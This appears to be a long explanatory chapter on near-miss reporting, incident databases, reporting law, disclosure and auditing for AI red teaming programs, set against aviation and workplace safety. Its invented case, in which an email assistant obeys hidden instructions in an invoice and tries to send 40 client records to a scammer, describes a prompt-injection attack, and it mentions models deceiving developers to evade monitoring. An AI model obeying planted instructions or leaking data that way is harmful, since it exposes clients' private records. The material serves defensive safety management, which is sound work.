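The pilot should keep the returned slip, because it proves that NASA received the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
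- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Because accidents don't qualify, the offer mostly rewards people for reporting near misses.

When a report describes a danger that still exists, NASA alerts an organization that can deal with it, though NASA can't order a repair. After a 2023 alert about markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews wouldn't mistake the area for an active one. By the end of 2023, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and draws lessons from them in a monthly newsletter.

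NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence for it is mostly a record of changes that reports contributed to, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

### Why a rising count can be good news

Changes in the number of reports ASRS receives do not reliably show changes in how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. In 2020 the annual number fell from 107,879 to 65,656 because the pandemic had grounded so many planes, not because flying had become safer.

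The number of reports depends on how many near misses occur and what share of them people report. Suppose the email assistant has 40 near misses a month and employees report 10% of them, or 4. The company then fixes some of the causes and promises not to punish anyone for an honest mistake. If near misses fall to 25 a month and employees report 60% of them, the company will receive 15 reports. A director who sees only the reports will think the product has become almost four times as dangerous.

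The company can check for this by comparing reports with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. For example, it could examine a random sample of sent messages each month for wrong recipients and see how many of the errors had already been reported. It should also divide its counts by the number of messages sent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts can't distinguish more harmful AI systems from more widely used ones.

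Automatic monitoring helps, but it misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People often don't report incidents because they fear the consequences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if lawyers couldn't obtain them for use in court.

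A company trying to encourage reporting should therefore never set a target for reducing the number of reports. It could instead set a target for how quickly it replies to them.

### What nine industries chose

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices its designers must make. The last column of the table lists suggested choices for the company with the email assistant.

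| Choice | Options | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Employees, clients and testers report to a safety team outside the product team |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | All three, with limited access to details of attacks |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to outside conditions), near miss or harm | Near misses and harm; hazards go straight into the register |
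| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for near misses, mandatory for known leaks |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that an investigator can ask questions |
| What happens afterward | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation, a reply to the reporter, and sharing of the lesson |

Designers of a reporting system should first decide whether its goal is learning or accountability. Few systems manage both, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation uses separate systems. Airlines have to report certain accidents to the FAA, while crews may report near misses to NASA. Other industries also tend to require reports of severe harm and leave near-miss reports voluntary.

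Mandatory reporting can work, although companies look for ways around it. Wei and Heim cite a study that linked a 10.1% drop in identity theft complaints to a requirement that companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% drop in complaints about data breaches.

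A well-designed reporting system doesn't guarantee that anyone will take part. The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its system on ASRS and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An industry-wide system for AI could also have low participation, since developers compete intensely and share few technical details. They also have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programs. One company can set up an internal system much more easily because it doesn't need its competitors to agree.

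Wei and Heim chose industries for their well-established reporting systems, so their review can't show how often such systems fail. They also didn't compare costs with benefits, and they left out security incidents, the kind red teams know best.

### What counts as an AI near miss

AI near misses have no standard definition, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them. A workable definition is an event in a live product in which an AI system could have caused harm, or helped an attacker cause it, but a control, a person or luck prevented it. The company with the email assistant should use this definition to separate three kinds of records.

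A **red team finding** comes from a deliberate test. For example, a tester hides instructions in an email to a test copy of the assistant, which then sends the tester a fake client file. The company learns that the attack works, but this isn't a near miss because no client was in danger.

A **stopped attack** involves a real adversary. For example, a scammer's email gets through the filter and the assistant tries to send the scammer real client records, but the permission check blocks the message. This is a serious near miss because the permission check was the only control left.

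An **unprompted failure caught in time** can happen without an adversary. For example, an employee asks the assistant to send a salary file to Alex in accounting. The assistant picks a different Alex, who works for a supplier and is on the approved list, so the message passes the permission check. The employee notices the mistake and cancels the message during the mail server's thirty-second delay.

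A combined total of the three would be meaningless because findings increase when testers work harder, stopped attacks increase when scammers take an interest, and unprompted failures increase when employees use the assistant more. The company also needs a minimum threshold for counting attacks, since its filter may block thousands of crude ones. It could count an attack as a near miss only if the attack gets past at least one control.

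*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures involving AI agents, makes a similar division. Each record gets one label for whether the agent acted, was the target, produced output that a person acted on, or only responded to a test. A company might prefer two separate fields, because one label can't record that the scammer targeted the assistant and that the assistant then acted on the email. But the registry's counting rule is worth copying. A campaign gets one record however many pieces it has, so 300 copies of the scammer's email would be one near miss.

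### From a report to a new test

A near miss can make people too comfortable. After the permission check stops the scammer, for example, the company may be tempted to close the report because the control worked. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened there the "normalization of deviance", meaning an organization getting used to a fault because it hasn't yet led to disaster. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that AI failures can also become part of ordinary work before anyone recognizes them as hazards.

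The investigator first saves the email, the text the assistant had read, the model and filter versions, the permissions, and a log of the assistant's actions. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence behind every action an AI agent takes, any signs of uncertainty, and the rule that authorized the action. Sidhu and colleagues add organizational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. These records will contain private mail, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

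The investigator can use the evidence to reconstruct what happened. In this invented case, an invoice arrived on Monday with instructions in white text on a white background. The filter let the invoice through because it read only the body of the email. When an employee asked for a summary, the assistant read the hidden text, gathered 40 client records and tried to send them. The permission check blocked the message and sent an alert to a mailbox that nobody opened until Thursday.

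A report that said only "the model was fooled" would be accurate, but it would leave the company with little to do except retrain the model. Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents usually arise from several contributing factors and can happen even when every component works as designed. Here, the filter worked as configured, but a developer had turned off attachment scanning in November because it delayed invoices.

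The investigator should also ask what would have happened if one detail had been different. If the scammer had taken over the account of a supplier on the approved list, the permission check would have allowed the records to be sent. The company therefore has another weakness to fix, even though that weakness played no part in what happened on Monday.

| Weakness | Corrective action | New test |
|---|---|---|
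| The filter doesn't scan attachments | Scan them before the assistant can open them | Hide instructions in several types of file |
| The assistant can read every client's records during any task | Give it access only to the files the task needs | Ask for a summary and try to make it open an unrelated file |
| A criminal could take over an approved account | Block client records from leaving the company unless a second employee approves | Attack from a test account on the approved list |
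| Nobody saw the alert for three days | Send alerts to two people on duty | Set off a false alert each month and time the response |

Each action needs an owner and a deadline, as in the hazard register. The company should add the scammer's email to its saved regression tests, then look for the same weaknesses in its other products and tell the person who filed the report what it changed. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies that linked analyzing near misses and acting on them to fewer serious accidents. It also notes that few studies have examined whether companies respond adequately or what workers think of the response.

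### What public incident databases can teach

A company can also learn from other companies' failures. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection inspired by similar ones in aviation. It accepts reports of near misses as well as harm, and by March 2025 it held 962 incidents.

Most entries come from the news, which rarely explains what went wrong inside a system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, conclude that the database has fallen short of its original purpose of helping developers avoid one another's mistakes. The editors have tried to get official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. An investigation can reveal more. After the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash, government investigators published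 detailed reports, from which a researcher identified 24 sources of risk.

News coverage is also selective. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that reporting favors sudden, newsworthy events over harms that are private or build up slowly. A journalist is even less likely to hear about an assistant that almost leaked a file. A company can use public databases to find hazards to add to a register, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how often something happens.

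### What the law requires

Legal reporting duties mostly begin after serious harm. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. The table covers the California and EU rules and the widely used definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is not a law.

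| Text | What counts | Does it cover near misses? | Does it protect people who report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Only in the case of deception | Yes, for employees who work on these risks |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | Yes, for people who report violations of the Act |
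| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Not separately, but incident reports should include related near-miss data | It encourages companies not to retaliate |
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No; a separate term, "AI hazard", covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident | No |

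SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. As quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, the clause on deception excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behaviour". The developer therefore doesn't have to report deception that a red team deliberately provokes.

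The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

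None of these rules would require the company to report the scammer's blocked email, because the company doesn't develop frontier models and nobody suffered harm. Data protection law might have required a report if the records had gone out, but the company has to write its own rules for near misses.

Those rules should also protect people who report their own mistakes. Whistleblower protections such as SB 53's keep employers from retaliating against employees who reveal a danger, but they don't spare employees punishment for their own errors, as the FAA does for pilots. The developer who turned off attachment scanning needs the kind of protection the FAA offers. The company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days, with exceptions for deliberate violations and crimes.

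Freelance red teamers may need protection too, since SB 53 covers employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended legal safe harbors for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Until a law provides these protections, the company can promise similar ones in its contracts with testers.

### Sharing lessons without helping attackers

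NASA can publish a warning about a confusing airport marking without helping anyone cause harm. The company with the email assistant has to be more careful, because a full account of its near miss would show other scammers how to hide instructions in an invoice. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, while sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for AI agents, adds that security reports need more information about the attacker, which makes them even more sensitive.

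Software companies handle this conflict through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw privately tells the people who can fix it, agrees with them on a deadline for the fix, and publishes the details afterward. Without a deadline, a supplier could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. If the deadline is too short, attackers may learn of the flaw before users have the fix. AI also makes long waits riskier, so Anthropic is shortening its own.

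The company could send the scammer's email and its own logs to the suppliers of its model and filter. It could also tell other businesses right away to check whether their filters scan attachments, since they can do that without seeing the attack. Once the suppliers have fixed their products, it could publish a fuller account.

For AI, the repair may never be complete. Wei and Heim note that developers can often patch a security flaw but may not be able to fix an AI safety problem as easily within the model. Hidden instructions have features of both, so the company shouldn't wait for a perfect model before publishing. It can ask whether other users can apply a control themselves, such as a permission check, and give them time to install it. Even then, it may be wise to leave out the exact wording of an attack that still works on other products.

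The company also has to decide whose names to publish. NASA keeps the names of people who file reports out of its database, whereas security researchers often want public credit for the flaws they find. An outside tester may want credit too, but the employee who noticed the wrong Alex, or the developer who turned off the scanning, should be able to rely on the company to keep their names confidential even after it publishes everything else.

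## Audit cycles and certification

The company with the email assistant now has a hazard register, retests, indicators and a way to report near misses on paper, but its staff may not be following any of them. A change to a control should trigger a retest, yet in the case of the scammer's invoice, a developer turned off attachment scanning and nobody retested the assistant. Safety managers look for such lapses with audits, which compare what an organization does with what it is supposed to do.

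### Who checks what

ISO 45001 requires the factory with the stamping press to run internal audits and management reviews. Certification is optional.

| Check | Who does it | What they ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees or contractors who don't run the process | Do people follow the system, and does it meet the standard? | A list of failures for the responsible managers to correct |
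| Management review | Top managers | Does the system still suit the organization, and does it have enough money and people? | Decisions about changes and spending |
| Certification audit | A certification body, which is a separate company | Does the system meet every requirement of the standard? | A certificate, or a list of what stands in the way |

An internal auditor can report that a machine press needs a better guard but usually can't buy one. Top managers can, so they review the audit results alongside injuries, near misses and overdue repairs. Similarly, if an auditor told an AI company that a third of its retests were late, its managers would have to hire testers, release new versions less often or knowingly accept the delay.

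Large organizations often add another layer of audits. The University of Queensland's *Audit health and safety practices* describes local audits by each unit's own safety staff, audits led by the central safety division, and audits by outsiders. The university also reviews the action plans from closed audits. An AI company could do the same review, because a manager may mark an action as complete when only a document has changed.

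### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

The usual guide to these audits is ISO 19011, which ISO revised in 2026. It gives advice, not requirements, so nobody can get a certificate for following it. Its seven principles are integrity, fair presentation, due professional care, confidentiality, independence, reliance on evidence and attention to risk. Since auditors can't check everything, they take samples, and they should look hardest where a lapse would do the most damage.

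An audit starts with criteria. Southern Cross University's audit policy defines these as the requirements, such as laws, contracts or the organization's own procedures, that the auditor compares the evidence against. One criterion at the factory might be that a supervisor inspects the guard at the start of each shift. The auditor reads the inspection log, watches a shift change and talks to the night operators. Observation and interviews can reveal that the guard is propped open even when the log has a tick for every shift.

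Sampling has the same limits here as in a test of the email assistant. Suppose the company's red team closed 120 findings last year, and its rules require a passed retest before anyone closes a finding. The auditor picks 20 at random and discovers that three have no retest. That is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so the auditor knows the rule was broken but not how often. A sample with no missing retests would also be weak evidence of compliance, because if six of the 120 findings had no retest, a random sample of 20 would miss all six about a third of the time. The auditor should therefore check every closed finding that involves a severe hazard and take a random sample of the rest.

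The auditor's starting point also matters, because the red team's test records cover only the tests that took place. An auditor who starts with the engineers' change log and asks for the retest that matches each change can discover missing retests. In this company's log, the auditor would see that a developer turned off attachment scanning in November and would find no retest for that change.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet one of the criteria. Certification auditors classify it as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system works, and as minor otherwise. One late retest is probably minor. Ten late retests with the same cause may add up to a major nonconformity, because they suggest that the retesting rule doesn't work.

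The *WHS self insurer audit report template* from Comcare, an Australian government agency, has a category called "not able to be verified" for procedures that exist on paper but that no real case has tested. A red teaming program is likely to have several of these. For example, the company may have written instructions for switching off the assistant's sending in the middle of the night, but if nobody has ever used them, the auditor can confirm only that they exist. The company could find out more by holding a drill.

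After the audit, the responsible manager has the missing retests run and finds out why nobody ran them on time. If the release software lets engineers publish a new version without a test record, for example, the manager could have it block such releases. The auditor later checks this corrective action.

### The three-year certificate

Certification bodies follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to Certifico, an Italian technical publisher, ISO added rules on the competence of workplace safety auditors in March 2018, the same month it published ISO 45001.

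The first certification audit has two stages. Auditors begin by reading the factory's documents and judging whether it is ready for the second stage. They then inspect the site, watch people work and sample the records. The factory has to deal with any major nonconformity before it receives its certificate, which lasts three years.

The auditors come back at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, a shorter visit that covers only part of the system but always includes the internal audits, the management review and the response to earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, the auditors assess the whole system again for recertification. The factory chooses and pays the certification body throughout, which gives the auditors a reason not to be too strict.

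### Auditing a red teaming program

An auditor checks whether a red teaming program runs as it should, while a red teamer tests whether anyone can break the system. A red teamer would try to get a message past the permission check that stops the email assistant from writing to strangers, while an auditor would look for proof that the company tested the check after its last change.

A clean audit doesn't show that the assistant is hard to break, because a program may follow all its rules and still miss an attack that nobody has thought of. Finding a flaw doesn't show that the program is well run, either. A talented tester may break the assistant in an afternoon at a company that keeps no records, where nobody will remember to fix the flaw.

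An audit of the company's program might look like this:

| Question | Evidence | Possible nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team test every severe hazard on the current version? | The register, compared with test records | No test of the attachment route since the last model update |
| Did each change lead to the planned retest? | The engineers' change log, compared with test records | No retest after a developer turned off attachment scanning |
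| Did the testers make as many attempts as they reported? | Raw logs | A report of 200 attempts, but only 140 in the log |
| Were the testers competent and independent? | Contracts, training records and interviews | A developer tested a filter that the same developer had written |
| Did the team retest findings before closing them? | A random sample, plus every severe finding | Three of 20 findings closed without a retest |
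| Did the results affect releases? | Minutes of release meetings | Managers approved a version before the results arrived |

Someone outside the red team has to do the audit. A small company could ask the technology staff at its financial auditor, or trade auditors with another firm, as long as the auditor understands enough about AI to notice when 200 attempts differ only in their greetings.

The old security warning that red teaming "is not an audit" still applies, because people may hide weaknesses from someone who is grading them. The company can reduce this problem by keeping red teaming separate from auditing. A developer who tells a red teamer about an unreliable filter should get help with it, and the red teamer shouldn't give the developer's name to the auditor. The auditor only needs to know whether the team recorded the weakness and whether anyone acted on it.

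### ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier AI auditing

AI companies already have their own certifiable standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Its main clauses follow the same order as those of ISO 45001 and also require internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. A company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and justify leaving out any of the controls listed in an annex. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. Later that year, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

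Like ISO 45001, the AI standard lets each company set its own level of performance. A company could hold a certificate even if its assistant follows the instructions in 6% of malicious emails, as long as the company has assessed the risk, decided what to do about it and kept proper records. A customer can reasonably conclude from the certificate that the company has a process for managing AI risks, but not that the assistant is hard to fool.

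Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a deeper check for companies whose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. Independent experts would verify the companies' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The experts would need secure access to non-public material, such as training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models.

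The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They apply to the whole company because a test of a single model would miss the harm it can do before its release if staff use it internally or somebody steals it.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second level soon for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

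Under this proposal, auditors could also choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected, so a company couldn't pass by choosing easy measures. An auditor who designs a new test of a safeguard is doing something close to red teaming, so the boundary between the two jobs would become less clear.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. In ISO 45001 certification, too, the organization being certified pays the auditor, which threatens the auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

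The proposal is ambitious and mostly untried. Some of its contributors work for organizations that test AI models and could gain from wider auditing. The argument for it also draws heavily on older industries, so it matters how well audits have worked there.

### Yearly audits of products that change every few months

A yearly surveillance audit suits a factory whose press lasts for decades, but AI models change much faster. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, about two months later. If the supplier of the email assistant's model released models at that pace and the company adopted each one, the company would use about six models between yearly audits and eighteen over the life of one certificate.

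A yearly audit could still be useful, because the company's routines change more slowly than its models. The rule that someone must retest each new model, for example, could stay the same through all six releases. The auditor needs to sample several releases, though, since a team expecting an audit may take special care with the latest one.

Conclusions about the product itself go out of date much sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors write down the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it automatically when a condition fails. They also propose periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and constant automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

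The company could do the last of these with a short program. Every night, it would compare the assistant's model version, filter settings and permissions with those in the latest test record. If anything differed, it would mark the test result as expired and alert the product manager. The manager would then have learned of the change to attachment scanning the next morning, long before the yearly audit.

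### Does certification reduce injuries?

Researchers have studied workplace safety certification for more than twenty years, mostly OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. They can't simply compare certified and uncertified workplaces, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

Suppose that yearly injuries per 100 workers fall from 4.0 to 2.8 in factories that become certified, and from 5.0 to 4.5 in similar factories that don't. The certified factories end up with a rate 38% lower, but their rate was already lower by 1.0 before certification, which is called a selection effect. Their rate fell by 1.2 while the other factories' rate fell by 0.5, so certification may have prevented the remaining 0.7. This calculation is called difference-in-differences, and it works only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without certification.

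Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, used this method on American workplaces. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They then used propensity score matching to pair each certified workplace with an uncertified one that seemed about as likely to seek a certificate, judging by its recorded characteristics. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified. They also estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

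A Danish study with a similar design is less encouraging. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified ones. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification, and three years after it the difference was almost the same, at 15%. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

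The certificate may have had an effect despite the Danish result. Workplaces often improve while they prepare for their first audit, and some of that work could have happened more than two years before that audit. The estimates are also imprecise. A rough calculation that treats the two periods as independent gives a range from a further fall of about 17% to a rise of about 18%. The study is therefore good evidence against a large improvement after certification, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

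Accredia and INAIL's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports that certified Italian companies had an accident rate 22.6% lower across all activities in data from 2017 to 2021, and up to 40.9% lower in the chemical sector. Accredia accredits Italy's certification bodies, and INAIL is the country's public insurer for workplace accidents. According to ISSA, an international association of social security agencies, INAIL compares certified companies with all other Italian companies. This comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to certification, because companies that seek it may already be safer. INAIL has also promoted these safety systems since 2001, so it was evaluating its own policy.

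The Spanish evidence is harder to interpret. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a government survey of 5,147 firms. The table gives the average number of accidents per 1,000 employees.

| Type of accident | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

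Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and the certified firms had the higher rate. A handful of deaths at small firms could explain this gap, so it isn't good evidence that certification causes deaths. The figures appear to be averages of each firm's own rate, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000. Spread over the 1,898 certified firms, that single death would add about 0.05 to their average, as much as the whole average for the other firms.

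Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe the relationship between certification and accidents as loose, partly because certification alone explained 0.1% or less of the variation in accident rates. Most of the variation between small firms is luck, so that figure doesn't show that the effect is small. When the researchers allowed for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, and the difference was statistically significant.

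The survey may also have overcounted certificates. Even if every firm in the sample with at least 250 employees was certified, more than a quarter of the smaller firms must have been certified too for the survey's count to be right. That share is surprisingly high for a standard with about 160,000 certifications worldwide several years later. The researchers checked managers' answers against other records only when they could, and some managers may have confused OHSAS 18001 with something else.

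The smallest study found no overall effect. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified companies in Iran and three others for eleven years. At one certified company, the average fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 workers before certification to 4.9 afterward, but its rate had already been falling, from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, a year before certification. Rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed. With so few companies, the study could easily have missed a 20% reduction, and it relied on injuries that departments reported to their own safety office.

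An earlier review, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems* (2005), from the Institute for Work & Health in Canada, also concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against such systems. According to a summary by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research center, the review found 13 studies of acceptable quality, and most of their results were favorable. But only one study was of high quality, and it measured whether workplaces had introduced the system, not whether fewer people got hurt.

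### Why the studies disagree

Some of the findings only seem to disagree. In Spain, the industries with the most accidents had the largest share of certified firms, with a correlation of about 0.6 across 51 industries. In the United States, the workplaces that sought certificates were already safer than comparable ones. These findings can both be true if dangerous industries put pressure on all their firms to get certified and the safer firms respond first. A study that doesn't compare firms within an industry will then make certificates look useless, while one that doesn't account for certified firms already being safer will overstate the benefit.

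The studies also used different injury data. American employers record injuries themselves, so a company that wants to protect its certificate may record fewer of them. The Danish study used an insurance register, which a company can't edit, although a workplace that has just trained its staff to report accidents may file more claims. Danish law also already requires employers to assess their workplaces in writing, so a certificate can probably add less there.

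A certificate can represent very different amounts of work, so an average over all certified workplaces mixes the serious ones with the others. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces about their safety efforts and identified a small group with strong processes but little actual prevention, which they suggest may be window dressing. *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020), a review of how OHSAS 18001 succeeds or fails, also found that success depends on conditions inside the organization.

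People who sell or set standards may hear a more favorable version of this evidence. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Evidence for the effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems* describes a webinar the foundation held with the ISO committee responsible for these standards. The agenda listed the American and Italian studies and the Danish survey of safety efforts, but not the Danish study of accidents, although the two Danish studies shared some researchers.

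The American and Danish studies deserve the most weight. Together they suggest that a certificate is a fair sign of a safer workplace, but they don't establish how much of the difference certification causes.

### What a study of red teaming would need

Nobody could repeat the American study for AI red teaming today, because no agency like the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts leaks by AI assistants. Researchers would need counts of real incidents, along with the number of messages or users, from companies with and without a standard program. The data would have to start at least two or three years before each program, to show any improvements that began before the program did.

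They would also need many companies. Suppose an assistant has two known leaks a year and a good program would prevent 20% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, a study would need to follow about 180 assistants in each group for a year, and more if some companies attract many more attackers than others. A company that advertises its certificate might attract attackers who want to embarrass it.

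A faster study could use the results of test attacks as its outcome. Outside testers would attack both groups' products with the same methods and the same number of attempts, without knowing which companies had a program. The companies' own attack success rates wouldn't be comparable, because each red team decides how hard to try. A large developer could also choose at random which of its product teams adopt the program this year and which wait until next year. This would remove the selection effect that weakens the workplace studies, though the developer would have to keep the waiting teams from copying the others.

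### How audits fail

On December 11, 2005, gasoline overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The vapor exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank's level gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly in the previous months, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. In their 2011 report on the underlying causes, British regulators found that the depot's audits had checked whether a safety system existed, but not whether it was any good or whether people used it.

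The panel that examined BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion similarly complained that BP's audits focused on compliance and on whether the legally required management systems were in place.

These cases are part of a pattern. For *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae read 44 reports on major accidents and collected what investigators wrote about how audits could have helped. They identified nine kinds of audit failure, in four groups. The table pairs each group with an invented example from a red teaming program.

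| How audits failed | Example in red teaming |
|---|---|
| They misjudged how important a threat was | The auditor treats a missing retest as a filing error, although it concerned the theft of client records |
| They didn't lead to timely action while a known problem got worse | The auditor reports slow repairs every year, and every year they get slower |
| People were confused about their purpose and scope | Directors think that the auditor tried to break the assistant |
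| They neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork, or missed a threat while praising the organization | Every finding has a complete form, but nobody has tested the new calendar connection |

The last group includes what Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently". If an auditor misses the calendar connection and congratulates the team, the directors may have more confidence in the assistant than they would have had without an audit. Somebody can still test the connection if the auditor reports that it wasn't tested.

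Even when auditors notice a problem, the response may be weak. Another study by Hutchinson's team, *Audit masquerade*, examined 327 corrective actions from audits. Hutchinson discussed the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, which describes the link between audits and physical safety improvements as weak. Hutchinson added that some audits were poorly suited to exploring people's daily work. The AI company could repeat this study on itself in an hour by sorting its own corrective actions into those that changed the product and those that changed a document. If almost all of them are new procedures and reminders, the audits rarely lead to changes in the product.

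Some of the actions that audits call for are never taken. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the British safety magazine HSM, describes handsomely bound audit reports that sit unused, with the columns for deadlines and signatures left empty. It also says that audits find the same problems year after year.

Audits also take time from other work. *Auditism*, a reflection based mainly on shipping and fish farming, describes workplaces where people experience two realities, one for real work and one for administration. It doesn't measure how common this is, but red teamers could easily end up in the same position if they had to fill in a long form for each of thousands of attempts. The auditor should rely as far as possible on logs the testing software already keeps.

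### Are these only bad audits?

Defenders of auditing can reply that none of this counts against a good audit. An auditor at Buncefield could have asked to see the switch tested, and nothing in ISO 19011 prevents that. The British Safety Council sells audits, and its *Health and safety auditing* argues that regular audits give organizations data for setting goals and tracking progress, and that many recommendations also improve productivity.

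The accident evidence is also one-sided. All 44 reports in the study by Hutchinson and colleagues concern accidents that happened, so they can't show how many accidents audits prevented. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. Hutchinson and colleagues advise safety managers to check their own audits for these failures, rather than calling for an end to audits.

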